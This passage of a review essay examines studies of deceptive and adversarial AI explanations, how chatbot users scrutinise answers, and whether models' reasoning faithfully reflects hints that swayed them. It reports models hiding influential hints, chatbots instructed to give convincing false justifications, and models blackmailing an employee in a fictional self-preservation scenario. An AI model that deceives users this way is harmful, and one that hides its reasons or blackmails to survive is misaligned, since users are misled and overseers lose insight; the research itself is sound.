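A deceptive explanation moved belief a quarter of a point (plus or minus roughly 0.2) further in the wrong direction than a deceptive label did, for both true and false headlines. Danry and colleagues report an additional drop of 0.72 points for true headlines, but that figure is an interaction term, which measures how much the pattern for true headlines differs from the pattern for false ones, not how far belief fell.

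The quarter-point shift is modest and smaller than the effect of the label alone, but it reversed people's judgement. After a deceptive label, they still believed true headlines slightly more than false ones (2.61 against 2.39), whereas after a deceptive explanation they believed the false ones more (2.64 against 2.36).

### Were deceptive explanations more convincing than honest ones?

According to the titles of both versions of the article, people found deception more convincing than honesty. The evidence is that people changed their ratings more, on average, after seeing a deceptive explanation than after an honest one. For true headlines, the average change was 0.94 points with a deceptive explanation and 0.54 with an honest one. For false headlines, it was 0.68 with a deceptive explanation and 0.39 with an honest one.

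(The table with these figures labels its columns as headlines and trivia rather than true and false headlines. The text is probably right. The two columns contain 3,664 and 2,336 ratings, which add up to exactly the 6,000 ratings that 300 people made of 20 headlines each, and the split matches the 17 true and 11 false headlines in the published list.)

Much of this difference could come from people's initial ratings. They already tended to disbelieve false headlines, rating them about 2.0 on average, so an honest explanation could lower the rating by at most one point, while a deceptive one could raise it by up to three. As a share of the maximum possible change, honest explanations of false headlines moved ratings by about 40 per cent and deceptive ones by about 23 per cent. For true headlines, deceptive explanations had the larger relative effect, at 41 per cent compared with 31 per cent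 for honest ones.

Labels without explanations show the same imbalance. By the estimates in the table, a deceptive label moved belief in true headlines by about 0.7 points and an honest label by about 0.3. Someone who already half believes a headline has less reason to change her rating when the AI agrees. Danry and colleagues suggest that deceptive explanations may persuade because, like fake news, they are novel and emotional, but that isn't needed to explain the results. Comparing explanations with labels alone gives better evidence of harm, because both groups received the same labels.

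The effect of explanations also depends on how often the feedback is wrong. Averaged over correct and incorrect feedback, the gap between people's belief in true and false headlines was 1.08 points with labels alone and 0.94 with explanations. When all the feedback was correct, honest explanations slightly improved people's judgement, widening the gap from 1.94 points with labels alone to 2.16 with explanations.

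### Valid and invalid arguments

Danry and colleagues classified each explanation as logically valid or invalid. An explanation was valid if its reasons, when true, would guarantee that the label was true. They report that people believed false headlines less when the deceptive explanation was invalid than when it was valid (p = 0.02), and conclude that teaching people logic could protect them. For true headlines, validity made no significant difference.

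If this result is sound, an explanation's content matters, because both kinds of explanation contained a reason. But the researchers did not assign validity at random. Each false headline had one deceptive explanation, which was valid for four headlines and invalid for seven. The headlines with invalid explanations included "Dick Cheney Hanged at GITMO" and one in which Michelle Obama files for divorce. Those with valid explanations included one in which Elon Musk offers to buy Facebook and delete it. People may have found the headlines with invalid explanations less believable because the headlines themselves were more far-fetched.

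Showing the same headline with a valid explanation to some people and an invalid one to others would have separated the two effects. Comparing these ratings with those from people who saw only labels, without explanations, would also have helped. According to the text, the analysis includes only people who read explanations, but the table lists 11,780 ratings, the total for both groups.

Logical validity is also a poor measure of how informative an argument is. The explanation of the Musk headline counts as valid because its reasons include the conclusion, that he has offered to buy Facebook, but it tells the reader nothing new, much like "because I have to make copies". The explanation of the Cheney headline refers to a photograph of the execution, which many readers would consider better evidence than a repetition of the claim, yet it counts as invalid.

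In an exploratory analysis, Danry and colleagues had GPT-4 estimate how strongly the public would think each explanation supported its label. For false headlines, people moved further towards belief when the estimated support was higher (p < 0.001). For true headlines, the published coefficients imply almost no relationship. This again suggests that people sometimes responded to the explanations' content, though the support scores were GPT-4's estimates and not readers' own judgements.

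### Reflection, knowledge and trust

Participants also took a cognitive reflection test, a set of short puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. People who do well on such tests are usually better at spotting fake news. In this experiment, high scorers were not detectably better at resisting deceptive feedback, whether or not it came with an explanation.

After seeing a deceptive label, someone who scored one standard deviation above average on reflection rated false headlines about 0.16 points lower than an average participant did. After a deceptive explanation, the difference was only 0.05 points. Explanations might therefore remove a small protective effect of reflection, but the margin of error is too wide to tell. The experiment gives no evidence that reflection protects people, though it can't rule out a modest benefit.

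People who considered themselves knowledgeable believed false headlines with deceptive explanations about as much as everyone else did. Danry and colleagues write that this group was more likely to believe them, but that conclusion comes from one positive interaction term (0.18, p = 0.02). Adding the other terms that apply to the same people gives a total of about −0.05.

People who trusted the AI more were more likely to believe its deceptive labels, and explanations neither strengthened nor weakened this link. However, the researchers measured trust after the task, so some participants may have reported more trust because they had gone along with the system.

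### Trivia questions and the colour of the black box

For trivia statements, deceptive explanations added little or nothing to a deceptive label. Belief in false statements was 3.48 after the label alone and 3.47 after the label with an explanation. Belief in true statements was 2.43 and 2.25, respectively, a difference that was not significant (p = 0.19). Labels alone had a larger effect on trivia than on headlines. Many participants presumably didn't know whether Waterloo has more Underground platforms than any other London station, so they accepted the AI's label without needing an explanation.

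One figure in the preprint reverses the labels on an example, which raises a doubt about these results, though the mistake seems to be confined to the figure. The figure marks the statement "The black box in a plane is black" as true and the explanation that flight recorders are bright orange as deceptive. Flight recorders are in fact orange, and the full list of statements correctly marks the statement as false and includes the orange paint in the honest explanation.

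The list contains another reversed item. It correctly marks the statement that Bugatti cars are made in Italy as false, but the explanation coded as deceptive begins with "FALSE" and the one coded as honest begins with "TRUE". If participants saw those texts, the analysis counted correct feedback on this item as deceptive and incorrect feedback as honest. One reversed statement in 28 would weaken an average effect by about 7 per cent, and two would weaken it by about 14 per cent. Both reductions are too small to eliminate a substantial effect of explanations, so the mistakes don't explain why the results for trivia differed from those for news.

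Some of the material was weak. For example, one honest trivia explanation places the femur, the thigh bone, in the lower end of the leg. If people reacted to the quality of the arguments, GPT-3's poor arguments may have reduced the effect of both kinds of explanation. A current model could write better arguments.

### Persuasive explanations of wrong exam answers

Fan and colleagues used a newer model, Llama 3.3, to study what they call adversarial explanations. They imagine an attacker who cannot change an AI system's answer but can change how the system explains it. Their 205 participants each saw 40 multiple-choice exam questions with an AI's answer and a short explanation. The answer was right for ten questions and wrong for the other 30, where the model had written an explanation to make the wrong answer persuasive. The researchers removed the explanations that another model rated least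 trustworthy, so participants saw the more convincing ones.

For each question, participants rated how willing they were to rely on the answer, from 1 to 7. The main measure is average trust in wrong answers with adversarial explanations minus average trust in right answers with ordinary explanations. If people were good at spotting errors, this difference would be strongly negative.

The abstract describes trust in the two kinds of explanation as "nearly identical". This is true of the 65 per cent of judgements in which participants said they had based their trust on the explanation, where trust averaged 4.53 for wrong answers and 4.59 for right ones. Across all judgements, the averages were 4.38 and 4.75, a statistically clear difference.

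The first set alone makes people seem more easily fooled than they were, because participants chose their reason after seeing the answer. Someone who noticed an error from her own knowledge would probably give that knowledge as her reason, so the first set would exclude her low rating. When participants based their judgements on prior knowledge, average trust was 4.47 for wrong answers and 5.76 for right ones.

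The type of question made more difference than the overall average suggests.

| Questions | Trust in wrong answers | Trust in right answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 3.69 | 4.98 | −1.29 |
| Hard | 4.72 | 4.52 | +0.20 |
| Biology, medicine and health | 5.10 | 4.76 | +0.34 |
| Business and management | 5.07 | 4.56 | +0.51 |
| Mathematics and logic | 3.95 | 4.98 | −1.03 |
| Politics and history | 3.82 | 4.92 | −1.10 |
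| Social sciences and law | 3.92 | 5.04 | −1.12 |

People trusted right answers much more than wrong ones on easy questions, but trusted wrong answers slightly more on hard questions. The results for medicine are the most worrying in practice, since patients who ask a chatbot about symptoms can seldom check its answer. Fan and colleagues attribute the pattern to the difference between factual subjects and those that require reasoning. But people did well on politics and history, which are full of facts, so participants' prior knowledge of each subject may be a better explanation.

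Readers trusted wrong answers most when the explanations resembled ordinary expert writing. They generally trusted a neutral tone more than flattery or emotional language. Competent, honest explanations are normally written in the same style, so readers can't use it to spot wrong answers.

Fan and colleagues name less educated people, younger people and those with high initial trust in AI as the most vulnerable, but the differences between education levels are small. People with a master's or doctoral degree rated wrong answers 4.38 and 4.31 on average, respectively, while the averages for those with less formal education ranged from 4.37 to 4.53. Age made more difference among people over 65, who rated wrong answers 3.92 and right ones 4.94.

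The claim about initial trust conflicts with the study's own measure. People who trusted AI most at the start rated wrong answers at about 4.6 and right ones at 5.78. That difference of almost 1.2 points is about three times the average, so although these people were more trusting in general, they told right answers from wrong ones better than the average participant did.

The study can't show that the explanations caused the trust, because every wrong answer came with one. People might have trusted the answers just as much without explanations, as they did with the trivia in Danry and colleagues' experiment. The study also measured how willing people said they were to rely on an answer, which Buçinca and colleagues' experiment suggests may not reliably predict what they actually accept.

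### Whether content matters once there is a reason

The strict mere-presence hypothesis is probably wrong for AI explanations, because people notice some of what they read. The bogus explanations of song predictions seem to have reduced reliance, and participants in Kim and colleagues' experiment accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanations contradicted themselves. Danry and colleagues' results for validity also count against the hypothesis, though less reliably.

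People seem to notice an explanation's content most when they know enough to disagree with it. Participants in Fan and colleagues' study gave wrong answers much lower ratings than right ones on easy questions, but not on hard ones. The users of the diet app knew nothing about the algorithm except what the app told them, and placebic explanations satisfied most of them. These results fit a version of the hypothesis in which content matters as far as readers can check it, and beyond that a fluent reason has much the same effect whether it is good or bad. No experiment here tests this directly with a language model. Such a test would give people the same right and wrong answers with no reason, an empty reason or an informative one, on subjects they know and subjects they don't.

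If this version is correct, empty and false explanations should work best when they describe how the system reached its answer, which readers cannot check. The only direct evidence comes from the diet app study, which had 30 participants and used a fictitious algorithm.

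## What people do with explanations in ordinary use

Participants in most of these experiments could do little with an explanation except believe or doubt it. Someone asking a chatbot their own question can also look the answer up, ask the model for its reasons, or leave. These options might keep people from being misled by explanations of wrong answers, depending on how often they use them.

### Half a million replies to chatbots

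The largest body of evidence comes from recorded conversations. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin analysed 489,283 chatbot answers, each paired with the user's next message. The pairs came from ShareChat, which holds conversations that users of chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok shared publicly, and WildChat, which holds ChatGPT conversations from people who agreed to contribute them.

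A language model then sorted the users' messages into checking, challenging and accepting. If a chatbot says that applications close on Friday, for example, a user who replies "Where does it say that?" is checking, one who replies that the notice says Monday is challenging, and one who goes on to ask about the application form is accepting. The researchers call both checking and challenging "scrutiny". They excluded messages that did not respond to a checkable claim or recommendation, which left 368,644 pairs.

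Users scrutinised 28.7 per cent of these answers (30.3 per cent in ShareChat and 25.2 per cent in WildChat). The true rate is probably higher, because a human reviewer agreed with about nine in ten of the checking and challenging labels but only 81 per cent of the accepting ones. A message wrongly labelled as accepting either is scrutiny or should not have been counted, and correcting either mistake raises the rate. A rough calculation from the reviewer's figures gives a range of 29 to 44 per cent.

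People therefore question chatbots fairly often, but the rate does not show how many errors they catch, because nobody coded whether the answers were right. If nine answers in ten were right, at least 65 per cent of the answers people questioned would have been right. So the data cannot show whether people rely too much on chatbots or how well they tell right answers from wrong ones. Challenging an answer also includes proposing an alternative, so some of these users may have just wanted something different.

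### What came before a question or an objection

Biswas and Lin looked for eleven features in the chatbots' answers and compared how users responded when each was present or absent. In the table, a ratio of 1.83 means that the number of checks per acceptance was 1.83 times as high after answers with the feature as after similar answers without it.

| Feature of the answer | Checking | Challenging |
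|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 1.83 | 2.09 |
| Web address | 1.73 | 1.86 |
| Disclaimer | 1.47 | 1.67 |
| Suggestion to verify | 1.23 | 1.24 |
| Appeal to research, experts or other authority | 1.18 | 1.07 |
| Uncertain wording | 1.10 | 1.04 |

(The row for web addresses comes from an analysis with coarser controls.)

These are associations, and in some of them cause and effect may be reversed. For example, a user who has just asked for a source is more likely to receive a web address, and may already be inclined to question answers. The analysis controlled for the topic, the model and the length of the answer, among other things, but not for whether the user had questioned an earlier answer.

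The features also predicted users' responses poorly, with an AUC of 0.55, where 0.5 is chance. The conversation's topic and purpose and the answer's position in it reached 0.59. Users questioned more than 70 per cent of the answers in 14 per cent of the longer conversations about technical help, but in only 5 per cent of those about writing. Yet *WildClaims* (2025) gives examples from WildChat in which answers to requests for help writing a profile, a legal text and a piece of fiction all contained factual claims that needed verification.

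Appeals to authority, such as "research suggests", are the closest thing in these records to an empty reason. Such phrases appeared in 31.9 per cent of answers, while only 1.3 per cent of answers contained a web address. Some platforms' records omit sources that users may have seen on screen, so the real gap is probably smaller. Users questioned answers with these phrases slightly more often than other answers, so there is no sign that the phrases discouraged scrutiny. But the phrases may be more common in answers on disputed subjects, where people would ask more questions anyway.

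Reasoning traces were not consistently associated with more or less scrutiny. Users challenged answers with a recorded trace more often in ShareChat (a ratio of 1.50) but less often in WildChat (0.86). ShareChat users also scrutinised 37.6 per cent of answers from ChatGPT's reasoning models and 32.5 per cent of those from its other models. People may ask reasoning models harder or more contentious questions, and the records do not show whether anyone read the traces.

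### Questioning reasons and questioning facts

Checking includes requests for evidence, for the grounds of a claim and for simple confirmation, so these data cannot show whether users questioned the model's reasons or only its facts. Biswas and Lin also could not compare answers with and without explanations, because none of the eleven features recorded whether an answer gave reasons.

Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) covers 9,830 conversations with its chatbot, Claude, from one week in January 2026, all with several exchanges. It recorded separately whether users questioned Claude's reasoning by asking for its rationale and whether they checked facts. It also compared conversations in which Claude produced an "artifact", such as a document, a piece of code or an app, with those in which it did not.

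| Share of conversations in which users | No artifact | Artifact |
|---|---|---|
| Questioned the reasoning | 16.2% | 13.0% |
| Checked facts | 9.2% | 5.5% |

In these conversations, users questioned the reasoning more often than they checked facts. The real difference may be smaller, because people can check a fact in a search engine without the chat showing it, but they have to ask Claude for its reasons. Both rates are per conversation, so they can't be compared with the 28.7 per cent above, which is a share of individual answers.

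Anthropic suggests users may question artifacts less because they look finished. It adds that accuracy may matter less for some artifacts, such as a page design, and that users may test them elsewhere, for instance by running the code. The company was studying its own product and used its own model to classify the conversations. It believes these users were probably early adopters already comfortable with AI.

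A user who asks a model for its reasons receives another self-explanation, and the conversations that Biswas and Lin studied give some idea of what users do next. After checking an answer, users accepted the new answer in their next message in 44 per cent of cases, checked again in 22 per cent and challenged it in 17 per cent. After accepting an answer, they accepted the next one in 65 per cent of cases, checked it in 8 per cent and challenged it in 10 per cent. (The remaining messages counted as none of these.) Much of this difference arises because users question answers far more throughout some conversations than others. The records also can't show whether users who moved on had received a good reason or a merely convincing one.

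### Planted errors in realistic tasks

Researchers can test whether asking for reasons helps only if they know which answers are wrong. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) planted the errors themselves. Their laboratory study used realistic tasks but did not record ordinary use. The 77 participants, recruited from two universities, worked on their own computers with a chatbot based on GPT-4. They ranked 15 items by their importance for survival on the moon or in a desert, summarised a 700-word article about sneezing, and planned a trip to Copenhagen, with 15 minutes for each task. They also repeated the ranking for the other setting without the chatbot.

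The chatbot ranked the survival items incorrectly, its summary contained 11 false details, and its travel advice contained 20. It was instructed to give "convincing but false justifications" when participants asked about the ranking. For example, it might claim that matches are crucial on the moon because oxygen is limited.

For the summary and the trip, Liu and colleagues measured overreliance by how many of the planted errors ended up in participants' work. For the ranking, they measured how much worse participants did with the chatbot than without it. They also recorded clicks, scrolling and typing, and used software to group similar stretches of activity. Four of the five patterns they found concern how participants worked:

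| Task | Higher overreliance | Lower overreliance |
|---|---|---|
| Trip | Copied or pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs | Did so one to three times a minute, sometimes editing the text afterwards |
| Ranking | Returned to the chatbot for each item | Read the chatbot's answer, then finished the ranking alone |
| Summary | Scrolled quickly to a place to copy or paste a long passage | Made small edits at particular points in the text |
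| Summary and trip | No matching pattern | Read the task closely near the start |

The copying results partly follow from how the study measured overreliance. Someone who pastes a paragraph containing three errors submits all three unless she edits it, so frequently copying long passages is nearly the same as overreliance by that measure. Early reading is more informative because it happened before participants had much of the chatbot's text to copy. But it might reflect motivation, and more motivated people may catch more errors for other reasons.

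In the fifth pattern, seen in nine participants during the ranking task, people paused for a long time and then typed and reworded a message to the chatbot. Their questions included "Why are salt tablets useful?" and "But there is no air on the moon?" The pattern appeared among people with high overreliance but never among those with low overreliance. One participant who had discussed a disagreement with the chatbot said "it convinced me".

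These questions would probably count as scrutiny in a conversation log, so a user can look vigilant there and still adopt a wrong answer after asking for reasons. This is the main reason the 28.7 per cent figure is not reassuring.

Liu and colleagues suggest that these participants sensed a problem but failed to look for outside evidence. However, the ranking task did not allow outside sources. The researchers had also told everyone to use the chatbot and warned that they might be paid less if they didn't. Nine people is a small sample, and no comparison group used a chatbot that gave no justifications, so the study can't show that the false justifications caused the overreliance. A real chatbot might also have admitted the mistake.

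### When people verify

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews research relevant to chatbots that organisations offer to customers, patients or staff. It separates three things that many studies treat as one: whether people suspect that an answer may be wrong, whether they check it, and whether they act on it. Checking can also fail to reveal the error, as it did for the participants who raised their doubts with the chatbot in Liu and colleagues' study.

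All 18 studies in Blanchard and colleagues' summary table examined reliance, but only six examined verification and two examined skepticism, so evidence on when people verify answers is thin. Blanchard and colleagues argue that sources help by making answers easier to verify, while explanations may make an answer feel complete without making it easier to assess. This is plausible, but it rests largely on the experiment by Kim and colleagues, in which most participants never opened a source and explanations reduced follow-up questions.

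General warnings seem to do little. In a trial that the review covers, Kıyak and colleagues found that the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. Specific information worked better. Cabrera and colleagues told people where a system tended to fail, which helped them catch its errors in three kinds of task. People might also check more when they know that a subject is risky, such as medicine or law, but none of the studies tested this by comparing different kinds of content.

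People who trust a language model less don't necessarily rely on it less. *PaperTrail* (2026) describes an interface that shows the evidence for each claim in answers about academic papers. The 26 participants reported less trust in the model when they used this interface (p = 0.015), but their reliance did not change detectably (p = 0.313). The experiment was small enough that it could have missed a moderate change, and several participants did little editing because they were short of time.

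### What conversation logs leave out

Biswas and Lin's logs don't show whether a user silently accepted an answer or checked it elsewhere, so reliance could be higher or lower than their data suggest. Suppose three people receive the same wrong application deadline from a chatbot. The first believes it and asks about the form. The second finds the right date on the agency's website and then also asks about the form. The third closes the window. In the data, the first two would both count as accepting the answer, and the third would be missing because they sent no further message.

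The harm from a wrong answer also tends to occur outside the chat. In the American case *Mata v. Avianca*, a judge sanctioned lawyers who had filed court decisions invented by an AI system, and a chat log would not show that filing.

A log also cannot show whether an explanation was faithful, because it records the model's explanation but not the process that produced the answer. This is true even if the log includes a reasoning trace, which is just more generated text.

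An experiment in a real product could solve part of this problem. A company could give some users answers with reasons and others the same answers without them, then track the results in tasks where errors come to light, such as writing code that is then tested. As of autumn 2026, no published field experiment seems to have varied explanations in a deployed chatbot. Blanchard and colleagues describe field studies of organisations' chatbots as rare. The one study they label a field experiment in their table, by Dell'Acqua and colleagues with consultants at Boston Consulting Group, varied training in how to prompt the model, not the explanations people saw. Any claim that explanations make people accept more wrong answers in ordinary use is therefore still an inference from laboratory studies.

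## Tests of whether models' explanations match their behaviour

Experiments can test faithfulness more directly than conversation logs can, because researchers can change the input and see how the answer changes. Some experiments add something to the input that influences the answer, then check whether the explanation mentions it. Others check whether the explanation helps a reader predict the model's answer to a related question. Models' explanations of their own answers do badly on the first kind of test and fairly well on the second.

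### Planting a hint

Turpin and colleagues introduced the hint test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They added misleading cues to prompts, such as an answer attributed to an expert, and found that the cues shifted models' answers without appearing in the written reasoning. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran a large recent version with multiple-choice questions. For a question whose right answer is A, it works like this:

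1. The model answers the question on its own and picks, say, A.
2. The model answers again with a hint towards a wrong option, such as a sentence stating that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
3. If the answer changes to C, the hint counts as having influenced it. All other cases drop out.
4. For the influenced answers, a classifier checks whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint.

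The result is an acknowledgement rate, the share of influenced answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint. Researchers usually call it a faithfulness rate, although it measures only whether the reasoning leaves out one known cause of the answer.

Chen, Benton and colleagues applied the test to reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). According to Young, when a hint influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it only 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. When training led models to exploit such hints more often, they mentioned doing so in their reasoning in fewer than 2 per cent of cases.

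### Twelve open models in 2026

Young tested 12 reasoning models whose parameters anyone can download on 498 questions with six kinds of hint. The share of answers changed is calculated from the published counts.

| Hint | Answers changed | Acknowledged (Claude as judge) | Acknowledged (keywords, then a panel of models) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 11% | 35.5% | 68.6% |
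| A professor believes this option is right | 34% | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data attached to the question name this option as the key | 26% | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this option | 47% | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got this option from the answer key without permission | 54% | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The sixth hint moved the target option to the top of the list and changed only about 3 per cent of answers. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, the reasoning acknowledged 69.7 per cent of the influential hints overall. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models did not consistently have higher rates.

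The two measures differ most for the professor hint. The keyword search counts any mention of what the professor believes, while Claude classified traces by whether the reasoning depended on the hint. Nearly all of these traces seem to have mentioned the professor, but Claude classified only about half as depending on the hint. Whether the other half count as faithful depends on whether a passing mention is enough. Young did not check either measure against human labels.

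The choice of method can change the result considerably. DeepSeek-R1's acknowledgement rate was 39 per cent in the 2025 study, but Young obtained 74.8 per cent with Claude as judge and 94.8 per cent with the other measure. Young's hints were more explicit, the model may have changed between the studies, and Claude applied a broader definition of acknowledgement than the earlier study.

Chance could also lower some acknowledgement rates, because when an answer switches by accident, there is no influence to be acknowledged in the reasoning. If as many answers switched by accident under the earlier-conversation hint as when Young reordered the options, accidents would make up more than a quarter of the 650 cases counted as influenced by that hint.

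These rates cover only answers that a planted hint had changed, so they don't measure how often users meet unfaithful explanations. Among all answers given with one of the five written hints, about 10 per cent followed the hint without acknowledging it, by Claude's standard. For the professor hint alone, the figure was about 16 per cent. That hint is the closest to ordinary use, because people often mention what someone else thinks but seldom paste an answer key into a chatbot.

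Models' explanations can also leave out causes that researchers did not plant. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) studied a small model that decided whether to interview job candidates. They note that when a candidate's ethnicity or gender sways the decision, the model's reasoning almost never mentions it. There is still no good estimate of how common such omissions are across everyday questions.

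### What reaches the user

Many users see only the final reply, which may leave out something in the trace. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) searched for hint-related keywords in the traces and replies of the same 12 models.

| Where the keywords appeared | Share of influenced answers |
|---|---|
| Trace and reply | 32.4% |
| Trace only | 55.4% |
| Reply only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

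So a user who reads only the reply would see the hint mentioned about a third of the time. This rate also varied widely between models. None of the 819 influenced replies from OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B contained a keyword, although 93 per cent of its traces did.

The gap may be smaller than it looks. The prompt told models to select one answer and did not ask for an explanation, so some replies may have contained little besides the answer. The keywords also included common words such as "source", "evaluation" and "consistent", which are more likely to appear by chance in a long trace than in a short reply. However, chance matches can't easily explain differences as large as GPT-OSS-120B's.

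By autumn 2026, nobody seems to have published hint-test rates for that year's leading closed models. One reason may be that the test only works on models that follow hints. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that such tests lose their usefulness as models improve. They quote Anthropic's statement, in its documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5, that it had no "viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness". The tests still work on open models. Qwen3.5-27B, one of the newest models in Young's set, followed hints more often than any other.

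### An omitted cause and an invented account

Reasoning that leaves out an influential hint is an incomplete account of how the model reached its answer, but it may still include other factors that mattered. Suppose a prompt says that a professor favours option C. This leads the model to search harder for reasons to choose C, and the two it finds influence its answer. Its written reasoning lists both reasons but omits the professor, so the reader sees part of what produced the answer but does not learn why the model searched for those reasons.

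Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, looked for evidence of this. They first ran the hint test on three small models, and at least 80 per cent of the influenced answers came out as unfaithful. They then took reasoning that never mentioned the hint and measured whether it had any effect of its own. Write *q* for the question, *q*ₕ for the question with the hint, *e* for the reasoning the model wrote without the hint and *e*ₕ for the reasoning it wrote with it. If *p* is the probability of the hinted answer, then:

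- direct effect of the hint = *p*(*q*ₕ, *e*) − *p*(*q*, *e*)
- indirect effect through the reasoning = *p*(*q*, *e*ₕ) − *p*(*q*, *e*)

In the second line, the model gets a question without the hint, plus reasoning it wrote under the hint's influence. For the professor hint, this raised the probability of the hinted answer in all three models on all three sets of questions, so the written reasoning carried part of the hint's influence. When data attached to the question gave the answer away, the direct effect was generally larger, which fits the model taking the answer from the hint and justifying it afterwards.

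Macar and colleagues followed the same influence sentence by sentence. They chose 40 questions on which a professor's hint swayed a 14-billion-parameter model, and for each picked a reasoning trace that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then gave the model the question without the hint, followed by the first sentence of the trace, then the first two, and so on. From each point, the model finished the reasoning 100 times. The share of hinted answers usually rose gradually as they added sentences. The hint seems to have biased many small choices, including whether to reconsider. The word "Wait" appeared 30 per cent less often in reasoning written under a hint.

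Zaman and Srivastava make a further, weaker argument. They generated many responses to each question and estimated the chance that at least one of 16 would mention the hint. For one model and the professor hint, it was close to 90 per cent. They take the rise with more attempts as a sign that single responses are merely incomplete, but the chance would rise for any model that sometimes mentions the hint. A model that mentions it at random in 13 per cent of its responses would reach about 89 per cent in 16 attempts. A user normally sees one response, which in this example would usually omit the hint.

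Besides giving incomplete accounts, models also give reasons that seem to have little effect on their decisions. Macar and colleagues studied models that blackmailed an employee in a fictional scenario and wrote sentences about the importance of their own survival. When the researchers regenerated the reasoning until such sentences no longer appeared, the decision to blackmail hardly changed. Sentences in which the models planned the blackmail had a larger effect. A reader who took survival to be the motive would probably have misunderstood why the models chose blackmail.

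### Outputs like any other

Sarkar holds that a model explains an answer simply by running again. He considers such explanations "outputs like any other" that give no special insight into the process behind the answer, even when the same prompt asks for both the answer and the explanation.

His example is the lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca*, who tried to check the invented cases by asking ChatGPT. It replied that the cases were real and available in legal databases, but that reply came from the same kind of text prediction as the cases themselves.

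The hint results fit this argument but do not prove it, since a model with some access to its own process could also fail to mention a hint. The argument can be tested further. If a model's explanation is a text like any other, readers should learn no more about that model from it than from a similar explanation written by a different model.

### Predicting the next answer

Mayne and colleagues ran that comparison as part of a broader test. They propose that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model's behaviour in related cases. The idea builds on *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023), which describes a hypothetical human reader who sees a question, an answer and an explanation, and then infers how the model would answer a new question.

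Suppose a model answers that a patient has heart disease and gives the patient's age as the deciding factor. A second patient's record is identical except that the patient is 20 years younger. The predictor first guesses the model's answer for the second patient from the two records and the first answer, then guesses again with the explanation. If such explanations are a good guide to the model's behaviour, guesses made with them should be right more often than guesses made without them.

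The researchers took their cases from seven collections of data, on subjects such as diabetes, income and moral dilemmas. In most of them, the two cases differed in at most two features. Their gain score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanations delivered:

gain score = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (100% − accuracy without)

A score of 100 per cent means perfect prediction with the explanation, zero means the explanation didn't help, and a negative score means it made predictions worse. For Claude Opus 4.5, prediction accuracy rose from 74.0 to 81.4 per cent, which is 28.4 per cent of the way to perfect prediction.

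| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Gain score | All five predictors wrong with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 66.2% | 71.5% | 15.8% | – |
| Qwen 3 4B | 69.3% | 76.7% | 24.2% | – |
| Qwen 3 8B | 72.2% | 80.3% | 29.2% | – |
| Qwen 3 14B | 72.9% | 82.1% | 33.9% | – |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 35.6% | 7.4% |
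| Gemma 3 1B | 63.8% | 70.1% | 17.5% | 12.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.4% | 81.2% | 36.5% | – |
| Gemma 3 12B | 71.6% | 81.2% | 33.7% | – |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5 nano | 69.5% | 79.5% | 32.8% | 8.4% |
| GPT-5 mini | 72.4% | 81.8% | 34.3% | – |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72.0% | 79.5% | 26.8% | 8.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72.5% | 81.8% | 33.8% | – |
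| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.6% | 82.4% | 30.8% | 5.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% | 7.8% |

(The last column covers only the ten models for which the article's main text gives a figure.)

On average, explanations improved predictions for every model, though least for the smallest ones. Above a modest size, larger models did not clearly do better. The gain score varied widely by subject, from 42.8 per cent on diabetes to 6.0 per cent on moral dilemmas, where explanations from some small models made predictions worse.

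Models sometimes give different answers to the same question, so no explanation could get a perfect score. For Qwen 3 32B, a predictor who always knew the model's most likely answer would have scored 77.8 per cent. The model's explanations scored 35.6 per cent, less than half as much. In the Qwen 3 family, explanations written for the user were more useful for predicting answers than reasoning traces, perhaps because the traces were about five times as long and their useful parts were harder to find.

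### Misleading explanations

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading when all five predictors guess wrong after reading it. This happened in about 15 per cent of cases for the smallest open model and about 7 per cent for frontier models. They attribute the errors to the explanation, but their definition does not require any predictor to have guessed right without it. Some of these cases may have been hard to predict anyway, so the figures probably overstate how often explanations misled all five predictors.

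In one clear example, researchers asked GPT-5.2 about a car that would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. The model chose to continue and explained that, with equal numbers at risk, it followed the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve, which that principle would have ruled out. Both choices spared the women. The researchers could detect this unfaithful explanation by comparing answers to two ordinary questions, without planting a hint. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same dilemma.

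### Models as predictors and people as predictors

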